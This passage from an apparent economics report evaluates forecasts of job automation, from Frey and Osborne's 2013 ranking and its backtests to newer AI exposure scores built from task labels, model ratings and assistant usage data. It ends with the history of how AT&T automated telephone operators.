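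The headline figure also depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk. Coelli and Borland calculated that 64 per cent of employees were in high-risk occupations with a cut-off of 0.5, 48 per cent with 0.7 and 31 per cent with 0.9. The difference between the highest and lowest shares is roughly 46 million jobs. Some very large occupations were just below 0.7, including delivery drivers and housekeeping cleaners at 0.69 and janitors at 0.66. The method gives no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.65, which would have put more than half of all jobs at high risk.

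### The estimate of 9 per cent

Frey and Osborne assumed that if machines could do an occupation's work, every job in it was at risk. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. One bookkeeper may spend the day entering invoices, while another spends half of it talking to clients. In studies published in 2016 and 2017, they used the OECD's international survey of adult skills, in which workers report the tasks they do. They estimated how those tasks were related to Frey and Osborne's scores and used the result to predict each worker's risk. They found that only 9 per cent of US jobs were at high risk.

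The gap between 47 and 9 per cent became a standard argument against the higher figure, and later studies that allowed for differences between workers produced estimates of 9 to 14 per cent. Coelli and Borland doubt that such differences explain the gap. The survey data cover only 39 broad groups of occupations and a limited list of tasks, so they cannot distinguish well between high-scoring and low-scoring occupations within a group. Suppose half the people in a group work in an occupation with a score of 0.95 and half in one with a score of 0.35, and the survey questions cannot tell them apart. The model would give everyone about 0.65, which is below the 0.7 threshold, although half the group had been well above it. Coarse data could therefore produce an estimate of 9 per cent. Coelli and Borland had themselves used the same approach in 2017 to put about 9 per cent of Australian workers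 at high risk.

Both figures derive from the same 70 labels, so neither is an independent check on the other.

### The first five years in the United States

Coelli and Borland then compared the scores with employment growth from 2013 to 2018, using the US employer survey for 701 of the 702 occupations. They gave larger occupations more weight. They tested only whether the scores helped to explain which occupations grew faster, since many other things affect employment and they did not expect a close match.

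The scores weakly predicted employment growth. An occupation with a score of 0 would have grown by about 13 per cent over the five years and one with a score of 1 by about 6 per cent. This relationship was statistically significant but explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth, a correlation of about −0.15. Dividing the occupations into two groups at a score of 0.7 predicted growth less well. Employment grew by 7.4 per cent in high-risk occupations and by 10.9 per cent in the rest, a difference that could have been due to chance.

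Coelli and Borland then added the older classification of jobs as routine or nonroutine and cognitive or manual. Routine cognitive jobs, mainly office and sales work, had grown by about 1 per cent, and each of the other three groups by 11 or 12 per cent. These categories alone explained 8.2 per cent of the variation. Adding Frey and Osborne's scores raised this to 8.4 per cent, and the scores no longer had a statistically significant effect.

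Comparing the scores with the routine index gave a similar result. The index alone explained only 5.3 per cent of the variation across the 666 occupations for which it exists, and adding the scores again explained almost nothing more. This is a poor result for a ranking designed to capture new technology, because the index relies on job ratings from the 1970s.

The scores added so little because they mostly agreed with the older approach where it was right. Frey and Osborne put 81 per cent of routine cognitive employment at high risk and only 12 per cent of nonroutine cognitive employment. They differed mainly in putting about half of nonroutine manual employment at high risk as well, but that group grew as fast as professional and managerial work. The number of personal care aides, an occupation with a score of 0.74, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million. The predicted shift of job losses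 towards low-paid service work did not appear in these five years.

There was some evidence that dexterity is a real bottleneck, although the scores had reversed its effect. Employment in the third of jobs that needed the least perception and manipulation grew about 6 percentage points less than in the middle third, but the most demanding third did no better than the middle. When Coelli and Borland added these groups to the scores, the explained variation rose from 2.4 to 5.8 per cent. Frey and Osborne may have chosen a useful characteristic but failed to capture its effect because of how they labelled occupations.

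The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that favours automation, extended the comparison to the end of 2021. Its short 2022 article *Oops* reports a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk and its job losses, which would explain about 7 per cent of the variation. Employment of insurance underwriters rose by 16.4 per cent, although their risk score was among the highest, while employment of recreational therapists, the occupation ranked safest, fell by 8.9 per cent.

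Two cases are too few to test a ranking of 702 occupations, so the correlation is more useful. The article does not explain how it was calculated, whether large occupations counted for more, or how changes in the official classification were handled. The final year also fell during the pandemic. ITIF presents the 47 per cent as a prediction that technology would eliminate those jobs, and compares it with the 16 million jobs the US economy had added since 2013. The comparison refutes this popular reading of the paper, but Frey and Osborne did not predict that the jobs would be eliminated.

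### Ireland, the OECD countries and Australia

*Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation* (2020), from Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, tested the experts' labels directly, without the model. It sorted the labelled occupations into the broad groups of the Irish labour force survey and gave each group the label that most of its occupations had. For example, six of the seven labelled occupations among science and engineering professionals were labelled not automatable, so the whole group was too.

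From 2013 to 2018, the groups labelled automatable were more likely to shrink or grow slowly than those labelled not automatable. Employment in the automatable groups fell by only 2 per cent on average. Almost 40 per cent of these groups grew, according to the study's main text, although its abstract is worded as if employment in them had risen by almost 40 per cent.

The Irish figures measure each group's share of all employees, so a group whose share falls by 2 per cent still gains jobs if total employment grows by more than about 2 per cent. The groups are also broad. One combines sheet metal workers, whom the experts labelled, with all other metal and machinery workers.

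The study's figures for the longer period from 2008 to 2018 reflect much besides automation. The share of drivers and mobile plant operators, a group with four occupations labelled automatable, fell by 24 per cent. This is weak evidence that the experts were right, because building workers' share fell by 47 per cent in the same decade, which included the collapse of Irish construction. Driverless vehicles had little to do with either fall. The share of assemblers, whom the experts also considered fully automatable, rose by 48 per cent.

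Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez made a broader comparison for the OECD, covering 2012 to 2019. Employment in its member countries grew less in occupations at high risk of automation than in others, and workers with little education appeared to be affected most. The direction again matches the ranking, but employment in the high-risk occupations still grew.

Australia is the only country in this group where the scores failed completely at predicting employment change. *The time-less threat of automation* (Cebulla, 2024) compared five measures of automation risk with the censuses of 2011, 2016 and 2021. It matched Frey and Osborne's scores to 335 occupations and found no statistically significant association with employment change in any of the five parts of the economy it studied: manufacturing, finance, information technology and professional services, public services, and retail and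 wholesale.

Three of the other measures had some association, but often in the wrong direction. In manufacturing, which lost a fifth of its employees over the decade, some of the occupations rated most automatable grew while those rated safer shrank. Even with all the measures included, the models rarely explained more than a tenth of the variation.

Slow adoption could account for part of this. Australian firms had about 29 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, a third of the world average, and Cebulla describes the country as a reluctant innovator. The closure of Australia's remaining car plants in 2016 and 2017 also makes the manufacturing results harder to interpret, and the comparison starts two years before Frey and Osborne published their ranking.

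### From 2019 to 2024

The most recent test is *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago by Broady, Dunson and Barr. They took the occupations at the top and bottom of a score based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, and matched 70 of them to Frey and Osborne's ranking. They then calculated the change in each occupation's employment between 2019 and 2024 from the US employer survey. Their means appear below, with medians calculated from their rounded figures for individual occupations.

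| Frey and Osborne's score | Occupations | Mean change | Median change | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 |

Mean employment change was highest in low-risk occupations, as the ranking implies, but lower in moderate-risk occupations than in high-risk ones. Small occupations can shift these means considerably because every occupation counts equally. Employment of models, who have a score of 0.98, rose by 131 per cent, and without them the high-risk mean would be about −6 per cent. Without prosthodontists, dentists who specialise in replacing teeth, the low-risk mean would drop from 8 to about 5 per cent.

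Some of the ranking's highest-probability predictions were right. Telemarketers, ranked most automatable with a probability of 0.99, lost 51 per cent of their jobs, switchboard operators (0.96) lost 47 per cent, and proofreaders lost 33 per cent. Other predictions were less accurate. Frey and Osborne considered roofers more automatable than roofers' helpers, but employment of roofers rose by 5 per cent while that of helpers fell by 42 per cent. Employment of industrial truck drivers, whom the experts had labelled fully automatable, rose by 28 per cent.

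For the 70 occupations, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.23 between Frey and Osborne's scores and employment change. A random ranking would do at least this well about three times in a hundred, so the relationship is probably real but weak, similar in strength to the one ITIF found. The result can be generalised only to a limited extent, because these occupations were chosen from the extremes of a different score and make up only a tenth of the ranking. The period also includes the pandemic, which reduced employment in many in-person jobs for reasons unrelated to automation.

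Wage growth does not support the idea that high scores meant falling demand. Average pay rose by 26 per cent in high-risk occupations, 21 per cent in moderate-risk ones and 22 per cent in low-risk ones. Pay for models, one of the high-risk occupations, more than doubled, which inflates the first figure. Where jobs disappeared, the remaining workers may also have been more experienced, which would raise average pay without anyone getting a rise.

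### Order, speed and size so far

The ranking has ordered occupations only slightly better than chance. The US correlations range from about 0.15 to 0.26. If scores and growth followed a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen occupations would have had weaker growth 55% to 58% of the time. Most of that success seems to come from clerical and telephone work, which the routine approach had already identified. Part of it may also reflect trade or other causes, since none of the tests can isolate displacement.

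The size of the job losses is harder to judge, because Frey and Osborne gave only an upper limit on what machines could replace, but the first five years allow a rough comparison. High-risk occupations employed 48 per cent of US workers in 2013, and their employment grew 3.5 percentage points less than that of other occupations by 2018. If they had kept pace, total employment would have been about 1.7 per cent higher. Even if automation caused the entire gap, it had removed only a small fraction of the jobs at risk, mostly by slowing growth. As a forecast of losses over those years, 47 per cent was more than twenty times too high.

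The paper's forecast of timing is too vague to have clearly failed. A decade or two from September 2013 means 2023 to 2033, so only the shorter horizon has passed. The available tests end in 2024 at the latest. High-risk occupations as a group had not collapsed by then, which is evidence against "relatively soon" but not against a change in the early 2030s.

What machines can do has changed since 2013 in ways that Frey and Osborne did not anticipate. Broady and colleagues review evidence that AI has narrowed all three bottlenecks, including a 2025 study in which several language models averaged 82 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with about 56 per cent for people. Frey and Osborne assumed that creative and social work would be automated last. They scored writers at 0.038 and developers of application software at 0.042, but waiters at 0.94 and roofers at 0.90. Large job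 losses from AI before 2033 would support their ranking only if they affected waiters and roofers before writers and software developers.

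## Rankings built for machine learning and language models

Researchers who score occupations by their exposure to today's AI generally put writing and programming near the top and building work near the bottom, the opposite of what Frey and Osborne found. Some scores are based on the human abilities that AI can imitate, others on judgments of individual tasks, and the newest on counts of what people ask AI systems to do. Which occupations come first depends on the method and, when an AI model does the rating, on the choice of model.

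### From abilities to tasks

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the best-known ability-based score in 2021. They took ten applications in which AI had improved, such as image recognition and translation, and the 52 abilities that O*NET rates for every occupation, such as written comprehension and trunk strength. Gig workers recruited online judged how closely each application related to each ability. Adding an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, A, and an occupation's exposure is a weighted average over its abilities:

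exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

L is the level of the ability that the occupation needs, and I is how important the ability is to the occupation. In an invented example, written comprehension has an exposure of 6 and trunk strength an exposure of 1. A job with a weight (L × I) of 20 on comprehension and 5 on strength scores (120 + 5) / 25 = 5. A job with the weights reversed scores (30 + 20) / 25 = 2. The calculation does not take into account the tasks people do in either job.

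Eloundou and colleagues did look, task by task. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors had rated tasks for their suitability for machine learning in 2018, and Eloundou and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Their raters asked whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality, and gave each task one of three labels:

- E0, no exposure: the task fails the test.
- E1, direct exposure: the chat model alone is enough.
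- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone is not enough, but software built on it could be.

"No loss of quality" means whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. An occupation's score, β, is the share of its tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2. O*NET's core tasks count twice as much as its supplemental ones.

The example table covers an assistant in a doctor's office with five tasks. The label for drug refills comes from Eloundou and colleagues' data, and the rest of the table is invented.

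| Task | Weight | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise drug refills and inform pharmacies | 2 | E1 | 1 |
| Book appointments | 2 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Take blood samples | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Write letters to patients | 1 | E1 | 1 |
| Reorder supplies | 1 | E2 | 0.5 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.5 and the weights to 8, so β is 0.56. Counting only E1 gives a lower bound of 0.38, and counting E2 in full gives an upper bound of 0.75.

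The results depend heavily on the half weight given to E2. With the human raters' labels, 2.3 per cent of occupations have more than half their tasks exposed if only E1 counts, 21.6 per cent if E2 counts at half weight, and 47.3 per cent if E2 counts in full. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it represents how much credit to give software that does not exist yet. They had seven newer models relabel nearly 19,000 tasks and adjusted the results to match actual use of the AI assistant Claude. They found fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores did at a weight of one half, but more when only direct exposure counted.

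The weight also affects the order. An occupation with only E2 tasks scores 0.5, and so does one with half its tasks at E1 and half at E0. Firms could start using AI in the second occupation at once, but in the first they would have to wait for someone to write the software.

The labels are rough. Eloundou and colleagues relied partly on contractors who had experience reviewing language models' output but did not come from a wide range of occupations. These contractors mostly rated general activities without knowing which occupations the activities belonged to. One activity, carrying out sales or other financial transactions, covers both casino cashiers, who handle cash in person, and online merchants, who do everything on a computer. Barbers received a fairly high exposure score, which Eloundou and colleagues called curious.

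GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, rated the same tasks. It agreed with the human raters in 81 per cent of cases on whether a task was E1, but only about 15 per cent of tasks were E1, so two raters assigning that label at random at the same rate would agree about 75 per cent of the time. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the human ones was only 0.22 for E1 but 0.59 for β. Agreement was higher for whole occupations, where mistakes on single tasks partly cancel out.

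All these labels describe what models could do in early 2023. Lund and colleagues trace a series of policy studies from 2024 to 2026 that still use the labels, although models have become far more capable since then.

### Scores from conversations with AI

AI companies can see which tasks people bring to their assistants. Microsoft researchers matched conversations with Copilot to work activities, which produced the score that Broady and colleagues used to choose their 70 occupations. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a measure of observed exposure that combines usage with the labels from 2023. They give each task a credit between 0 and 1 as follows:

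1. The credit is 0 unless Anthropic's data contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, about 0.0025 per cent of all traffic.
2. It is also 0 if Eloundou and colleagues labelled the task E0.
3. Otherwise the credit is 0.5 + 0.5 × a, where a is the share of uses in which Claude does the task by itself instead of helping a person do it.

An occupation's observed exposure is the average credit of its tasks, weighted by the estimated time workers spend on each. The table applies this to the doctor's assistant. Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed Claude authorising drug refills. The table's other figures are again invented.

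| Task | Share of time | Use of Claude | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise drug refills | 10% | None | 0 |
| Book appointments | 30% | Enough, 60% automated | 0.8 |
| Take blood samples | 40% | None | 0 |
| Write letters | 10% | Enough, 40% automated | 0.7 |
| Reorder supplies | 10% | Too little | 0 |

Observed exposure is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31, compared with a β of 0.56. Usage accounts for only part of the gap, since applying the same time weights to β would lower it to 0.40. Taking blood fills more of the day than you would guess from its place in a list of five tasks.

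Computer programmers came first in the actual ranking, at 75 per cent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were also near the top, at 67 per cent. The 30 per cent of workers who scored zero included cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Even in computer and mathematical occupations, Claude covered only 33 per cent of the work, although 94 per cent was feasible according to the 2023 labels. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) reports a mean of only 0.08 across all occupations.

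A score of zero may mean that Claude cannot do the task, or that people do it with another product. Mouchel and colleagues suspect that lawyers, for example, use specialist legal services. The second step of the formula discards the use of Claude for tasks labelled E0, about 3 per cent of the observed total, so the usage data cannot correct the old labels.

The larger problem is that Claude's users do not resemble the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4 per cent of US jobs but account for 32 per cent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 per cent of business use. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 per cent of jobs and account for 0.7 per cent of conversations. An occupation can therefore score high partly because its members like using Claude.

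Yin and Ogut built ten versions of a score that weights the 2023 labels by each occupation's share of conversations, changing only the source of the conversations, and estimated the effect of exposure on employment with each. Switching from consumer to business conversations reversed the sign of the effect in every release of Anthropic's data that allowed the comparison. Within the consumer data, the estimated fall in employment for a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure grew from 0.12 percentage points with the earliest release to 0.22 with the latest. When they reweighted the conversations to match the workforce, the effect shrank by 93 per cent for the Anthropic score, to about zero, and by 42 per cent for the Copilot score, where it remained statistically significant.

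Massenkoff and McCrory had supported their measure with projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau projects slower growth to 2034 for occupations with more observed exposure, by 0.6 percentage points for every 10 points of coverage, whereas its projections are unrelated to β alone. This compares one forecast with another, so it doesn't test the measure against actual job losses. Yin and Ogut found that 45 per cent of the association disappeared after reweighting.

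Usage data can also miss displacement. People who use an assistant at work still have a job, so conversations mostly record AI helping workers. Once AI replaces a worker, that person's work appears in the data only if the employer's software sends it to Claude directly.

### How the order turned over

The change between older and newer scores is easiest to see in their relationship to pay. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues matched several scores to the current classification of occupations and correlated them with log median wages. The correlation was −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's ranking, meaning that lower-paid jobs tended to look more automatable. For the AI-focused scores it ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, so higher-paid jobs tended to look more exposed.

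Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, studied the change in more detail. They used language models to split 1,961 O*NET work activities into 15,817 small actions, such as locating a leak or sealing a pipe. Software then grouped the actions by similarity of wording, without any information about exposure. Finally, Gao and Huang calculated the average score of each group under several measures, including an automation index of their own. The four groups that moved furthest were these:

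| Kind of work | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Gao and Huang, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work with tools | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Monitoring equipment | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Data analysis | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Planning and design | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Across all nine groups, the rank correlation between Frey and Osborne's scores and those of Eloundou and colleagues was −0.75, and with Gao and Huang's index it was −0.65. The reversal is less complete than these figures suggest, because averaging over nine groups removes most of the variation between jobs. The two ends of the ranking changed places, but the old and new orders are almost unrelated in between. The correlation between the 2013 scores and the 2026 index was −0.08 across individual occupations and −0.12 across work activities.

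Language explains much of the change at the top and bottom of the rankings. Across 618 occupations, Frey and Osborne's score had a correlation of −0.40 with the share of linguistic actions in the job, so the jobs they considered safe tended to involve more reading, writing and talking. These included writers and software developers. Eloundou and colleagues found that writing and programming were the skills most strongly associated with high exposure, and programmers now lead Anthropic's ranking.

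In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) tried to avoid tying a score to current technology. Three AI models rated tasks on four properties, including how much training data exists for them and how much they depend on knowledge that people cannot put into words. The resulting score still resembles other recent ones, and its correlation with β is 0.72. In a regression on nine earlier measures, the coefficient (not a correlation) on Frey and Osborne's score was −0.16. If the other eight measures are equal, an occupation that Frey and Osborne considered certain to be automatable therefore scores 0.16 lower than one they considered certainly safe, which is a small difference on Schaal's scale from 0 to 2.

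Office jobs that the 2013 ranking rated safe are now among the most exposed, partly because the measures define automation differently. Frey and Osborne included mobile robots, whereas a rater who considers only language models would label roofing unexposed. Both could be right about their own technology. But Felten, Raj and Seamans had gig workers rate ten applications before ChatGPT existed, and their index already puts planning and data analysis near the top. Gao and Huang think the order reversed because AI became able to handle language before it could handle objects. If robots catch up, the order could reverse again.

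### What the scores have in common

The index by Felten, Raj and Seamans and the labels by Eloundou and colleagues come from very different procedures, but *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between them. Close agreement between two independent methods would normally be good evidence that their results are right.

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, offers the less flattering explanation that both mainly measure how much thinking a job requires. Rai compared the scores for 773 occupations with simple indices of cognitive and manual ability.

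| Measure | Felten, Raj and Seamans | Eloundou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | +0.85 | +0.70 |
| Manual ability | −0.91 | −0.83 |
| Routine task intensity | −0.33 | −0.30 |

A single underlying factor accounts for about 88 per cent of the variation between the applications behind the first score, so rating translation and image recognition separately adds little. Both scores are higher in well-paid occupations, but among occupations with equal cognitive content, higher scores go with lower pay.

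Rai found that Webb's patent-based score for AI was almost uncorrelated with the other two (0.03 and −0.03) and only weakly related to cognitive content (0.13). Schaal cites a higher but still low correlation of 0.31 with the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Rai acknowledges that the weak relation to cognitive content does not make Webb's score more accurate, because nobody has established that it measures exposure to AI either.

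Language models do cognitive work, so a good score should rate cognitive jobs as exposed. But when researchers use the score to explain employment, they can mistake the effects of a recession or the spread of remote work for an effect of AI. Steele and Cruz cite a study that found a correlation of 0.7 between whether a job can be done remotely and its exposure to generative AI.

Comparing workers within the same broad class of occupation partly solves this problem. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) makes this comparison using a survey of the technology people use at work. Exposure still predicted who used AI software, and it was unrelated to the use of automated machinery, as it should be. But it predicted the use of information-sharing tools most strongly, so the index partly measures how much a job involves computers in general.

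### The same tasks rated by different models

Rating about 19,000 tasks by hand is slow, so most researchers now have an AI model do it. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested whether the choice of model changes the ratings. They gave three newer models the task descriptions and the rubric from 2023, then compared the labels with one another and with GPT-4's original ratings. Agreement between models fell as low as 57 per cent, and mean exposure differed 3.6-fold. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the average job had 14 per cent of its tasks exposed in one model's ratings and 51 per cent in another's. One model rated 3 per cent of occupations as high risk, and another rated 51 per cent as high risk.

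These differences carried over into estimates of AI's effect on employment, even with the same employment data and statistical method. The estimated effect on individual workers was up to 2.4 times as large with one model's ratings as with another's. For counties, switching models changed the estimate from a statistically significant fall in employment to an insignificant rise.

The models disagreed about the ranking of occupations as well as their average exposure. A difference in average exposure alone would not affect a forecast of order, because if one model gave every occupation 3.6 times the score that another did, both would produce the same ranking. But Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 placed them much lower. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists were about 10 per cent exposed according to GPT-4,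 just over 50 per cent according to GPT-5 and 80 per cent according to Claude.

The ratings from Schaal's three models agreed more closely, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.81, and the lowest involved the smallest and least capable model. Schaal asked about properties of the tasks, which may be easier for models to judge consistently than the time AI would save. Yin says that the rankings in the replication barely correlate with each other, so a rubric about time saved may be less reliable, although most employment studies use it.

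Newer models may give higher scores because AI has improved and their training data describes that progress. GPT-5 rated jobs about twice as exposed as GPT-4 had. But Gemini 2.5 is also newer than GPT-4 and gave the lowest ratings, so progress in AI cannot be the whole explanation. The models also seem to interpret the question differently. Claude's high ratings for supervisors and chief executives were based on the assumption that AI can manage people, while Gemini's ratings were not. Lund and colleagues report that models disagree most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work, while purely physical and purely linguistic jobs get consistent scores. The ends of the ranking are therefore more reliable than the middle, as they were for the change since 2013.

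Even a single model can label the same task differently when its settings change. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) found that changing only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, changed more than 20 per cent of the labels. Giving the models news reports and research abstracts about AI's abilities along with each task cut this to less than 1.6 per cent. Where the two methods differed, people and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72 per cent of cases. These labels are an improvement, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and news coverage may exaggerate what AI can do.

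GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, produced the scores closest to measured use of AI, according to the Financial Times. This may change, because use lags behind ability and could later move towards the newer models' ratings. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin recommends that researchers publish the range of estimates instead of a single figure.

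### Unemployment claims from 2010 to 2020

An unstable score could still be useful if it predicted who lost work. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested a decade of scores against unemployment claims. State unemployment offices in the United States record each month how many people receive benefits and what their last occupation was. Frank and colleagues collected these counts for 2010 to 2020 and calculated a rate for each broad occupation group, state and month:

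unemployment risk = recipients / (recipients + employed workers)

If 50 former construction workers in a state receive benefits and 950 people work in construction there, the risk is 5 per cent.

Employment totals are a poor substitute for unemployment risk. The correlation between an occupation group's share of a state's employment and its unemployment risk was only −0.13. For computer and mathematical jobs in Nebraska, the correlation over time was +0.86, so the group's share grew while more of its workers were claiming benefits. The backtests of Frey and Osborne's ranking compared the ranking with employment growth, so they could have missed job losses in occupations that were also hiring.

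Frank and colleagues first compared the scores with each other. They included measures of routine work and computer use, Frey and Osborne's ranking, the revision of it by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, Webb's three patent scores and the labels of Eloundou and colleagues. One score typically explained very little of the variation in another. The median R-squared was 0.068, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26, positive or negative. The closest pair, Webb's scores for AI and for software, had an R-squared of 0.494. Some disagreement is expected because the scores cover different technologies. Frank and colleagues also used the 2018 score by Felten and co-authors, not the 2021 index, which agrees closely with Eloundou and colleagues' labels.

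Each score was a weak predictor by itself:

| Score | Share of variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---|
| Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn | 10.7% |
| Share of workers with a bachelor's degree | 1.8% |
| Computer use | 1.3% |
| Frey and Osborne | 0.1% |

They then combined all the scores in a LASSO regression, a method that gives each variable a weight and can drop the unhelpful ones. This ensemble explained 29.8 per cent of the variation. A baseline model explained 57.4 per cent using only the year, the month, the state, workers' education and the skills that O*NET lists for the occupation. Adding the scores raised this to 75.5 per cent. Frank and colleagues interpret the increase as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment.

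Much of the improvement in fit may come from using many scores to explain few occupation groups. The data contain 140,274 observations but only 22 groups. Within a group, a score can vary only through the mix of detailed occupations in each state, so the scores mostly explain why some groups have higher unemployment than others. Twelve columns of random numbers would on average explain 12/21, or 57 per cent, of the variation between 22 group averages. The twelve scores in the ensemble are not random, and the baseline had already accounted for some of this variation, but a dozen extra variables will usually improve the fit considerably whether or not they measure automation.

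To guard against overfitting, Frank and colleagues trained the model on nine-tenths of the data and predicted the remaining tenth. The scores improved those predictions too. If the tenths mixed groups, states and months, as they usually do, this test is weaker than it seems, because the model was trained on every group. It could have learned that construction workers often claim benefits and predicted their claims in another state without any information about machines. Leaving out whole occupation groups would have been a harder test, as would training on the first half of the decade and predicting the second.

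The weights in the combined model are also hard to reconcile with displacement. In standardised units, Webb's robot score had a weight of +0.52 and the revision by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn +0.36, so higher exposure on these two measures went with more unemployment. The weights were negative for Frey and Osborne's score (−0.31), suitability for machine learning (−0.15) and exposure to language models (−0.04). Because the variables overlap, the individual weights mean little, and the model cannot show which technology, if any, put people out of work. Language models cannot have been responsible, because the data end two years before ChatGPT appeared.

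Several of the scores did not exist in 2010 either, so the study describes the past and does not test a forecast. Frank and colleagues say it does not establish causes and they would have preferred more detailed occupational categories. Claims also cover job loss for every reason, including the start of the pandemic in 2020. The scores' performance varied by place and time. Webb's were most predictive in California, and computer use predicted higher unemployment risk before 2016 but lower risk in 2020, perhaps because people who used computers at work could do their jobs from home.

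With only 22 groups, the study can at best show which broad kinds of work produce more unemployment. Office and administrative support, for example, combines switchboard operators, postal carriers and customer service representatives. Switchboard operators could disappear without visibly changing the group's unemployment rate, but a forecast of displacement order is mostly about differences between individual occupations like these.

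Frank and colleagues also tested how well the scores predicted changes in the skills that each job requires. This test used about 700 detailed occupations, which avoids the problem of too few groups. With the scores added, the model explained 61 per cent more of the variation than the baseline did. Exposure scores may therefore be better at predicting how jobs will change than which ones will disappear, which would fit Freeman and colleagues' finding that most change in what workers do happens within occupations.

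## Why an automatable job can last for decades: telephone operators and other cases

In 1889, an inventor built a machine that could connect telephone calls. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, replaced its last manual local exchange in 1978. A ranking of occupations by exposure to automation would have placed telephone operators near the top throughout those 89 years, which would have correctly reflected what the machine could do but would not have helped predict when the jobs would disappear.

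### Ninety years to automate one task

In a manual exchange, a caller told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she plugged a wire into a switchboard to complete the circuit. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace how AT&T mechanised this task, known as call switching. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first mechanical switch. He allegedly suspected that the local operator, a competitor's wife, was diverting his calls. In the version of the switch that spread, each turn of a dial sent an electrical pulse that moved selectors at the exchange until they completed the circuit.

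A few small independent telephone companies bought Strowger's system. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. Its engineers did not recommend mechanical switching for large cities until 1917. They expected it to cut the number of operators needed there by 70 to 80 per cent. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. The share of telephones in its network with dials reached 32 per cent by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940.

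In 1940 Rose Sullivan warned a Congressional committee that "in a few years" telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized". The last exchange converted 38 years later, in June 1978. It served Santa Catalina Island off California, which had about 2,000 residents. Sullivan was right about the outcome, and with 60 per cent of telephones already converted she had good reason to expect it soon. The Depression and a wartime shortage of copper slowed installation, but they account for only a small part of the delay.

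The usual obstacles to new technology do not explain the delay either. AT&T was the largest employer in the country, had plenty of capital, followed the technology closely and made its own equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross offer one explanation for the 30 years before AT&T began automating and another for the 60 years it then took to finish.

### The integral task

AT&T had built its business around operators. The operator who answered a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who did not know how to reach someone. A machine that only connected calls would not have done these other tasks. AT&T had to find new ways to monitor calls, provide information and handle emergencies. It also had to rewire exchanges, sometimes in new buildings, and hire mechanics to maintain the equipment.

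In large cities, a telephone number consisted of the name of an exchange and four digits, which a caller could say to an operator but could not enter on a dial with ten numbered positions. Telephone dials therefore had letters added to the digits, so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. Customers needed new telephones and directories and had to learn to dial, which AT&T taught through newspapers, radio and cinema previews. Regulators had to approve any change in prices, because the new system replaced wages with spending on equipment. Preparing an exchange took two to three years, although moving the wires from the old switchboard to the new machine took only a few minutes.

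Feigenbaum and Gross call a task like this an "integral task", one that enters into many of a firm's activities. In their model, a monopoly makes its product through several activities, each of which needs both its own task and the integral task. The firm can pay a fixed cost to automate any task, which lowers the cost of every unit it sells. Its costs are also lower in each activity where the two tasks are both manual or both automated.

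This further saving can block automation. Suppose that an activity costs 100 before any savings, that automating either of its two tasks saves 10, and that using the same technology for both saves 15. With both tasks manual, the activity costs 85. If the firm automates only the integral task, it saves 10 but loses the 15, so the cost rises to 90 even if the machine is free. Automating both tasks reduces the cost to 65, but the firm then has to pay for a machine for the integral task and another for each activity. If the market is too small to cover those machines, the firm automates nothing until they improve, their price falls or the market grows.

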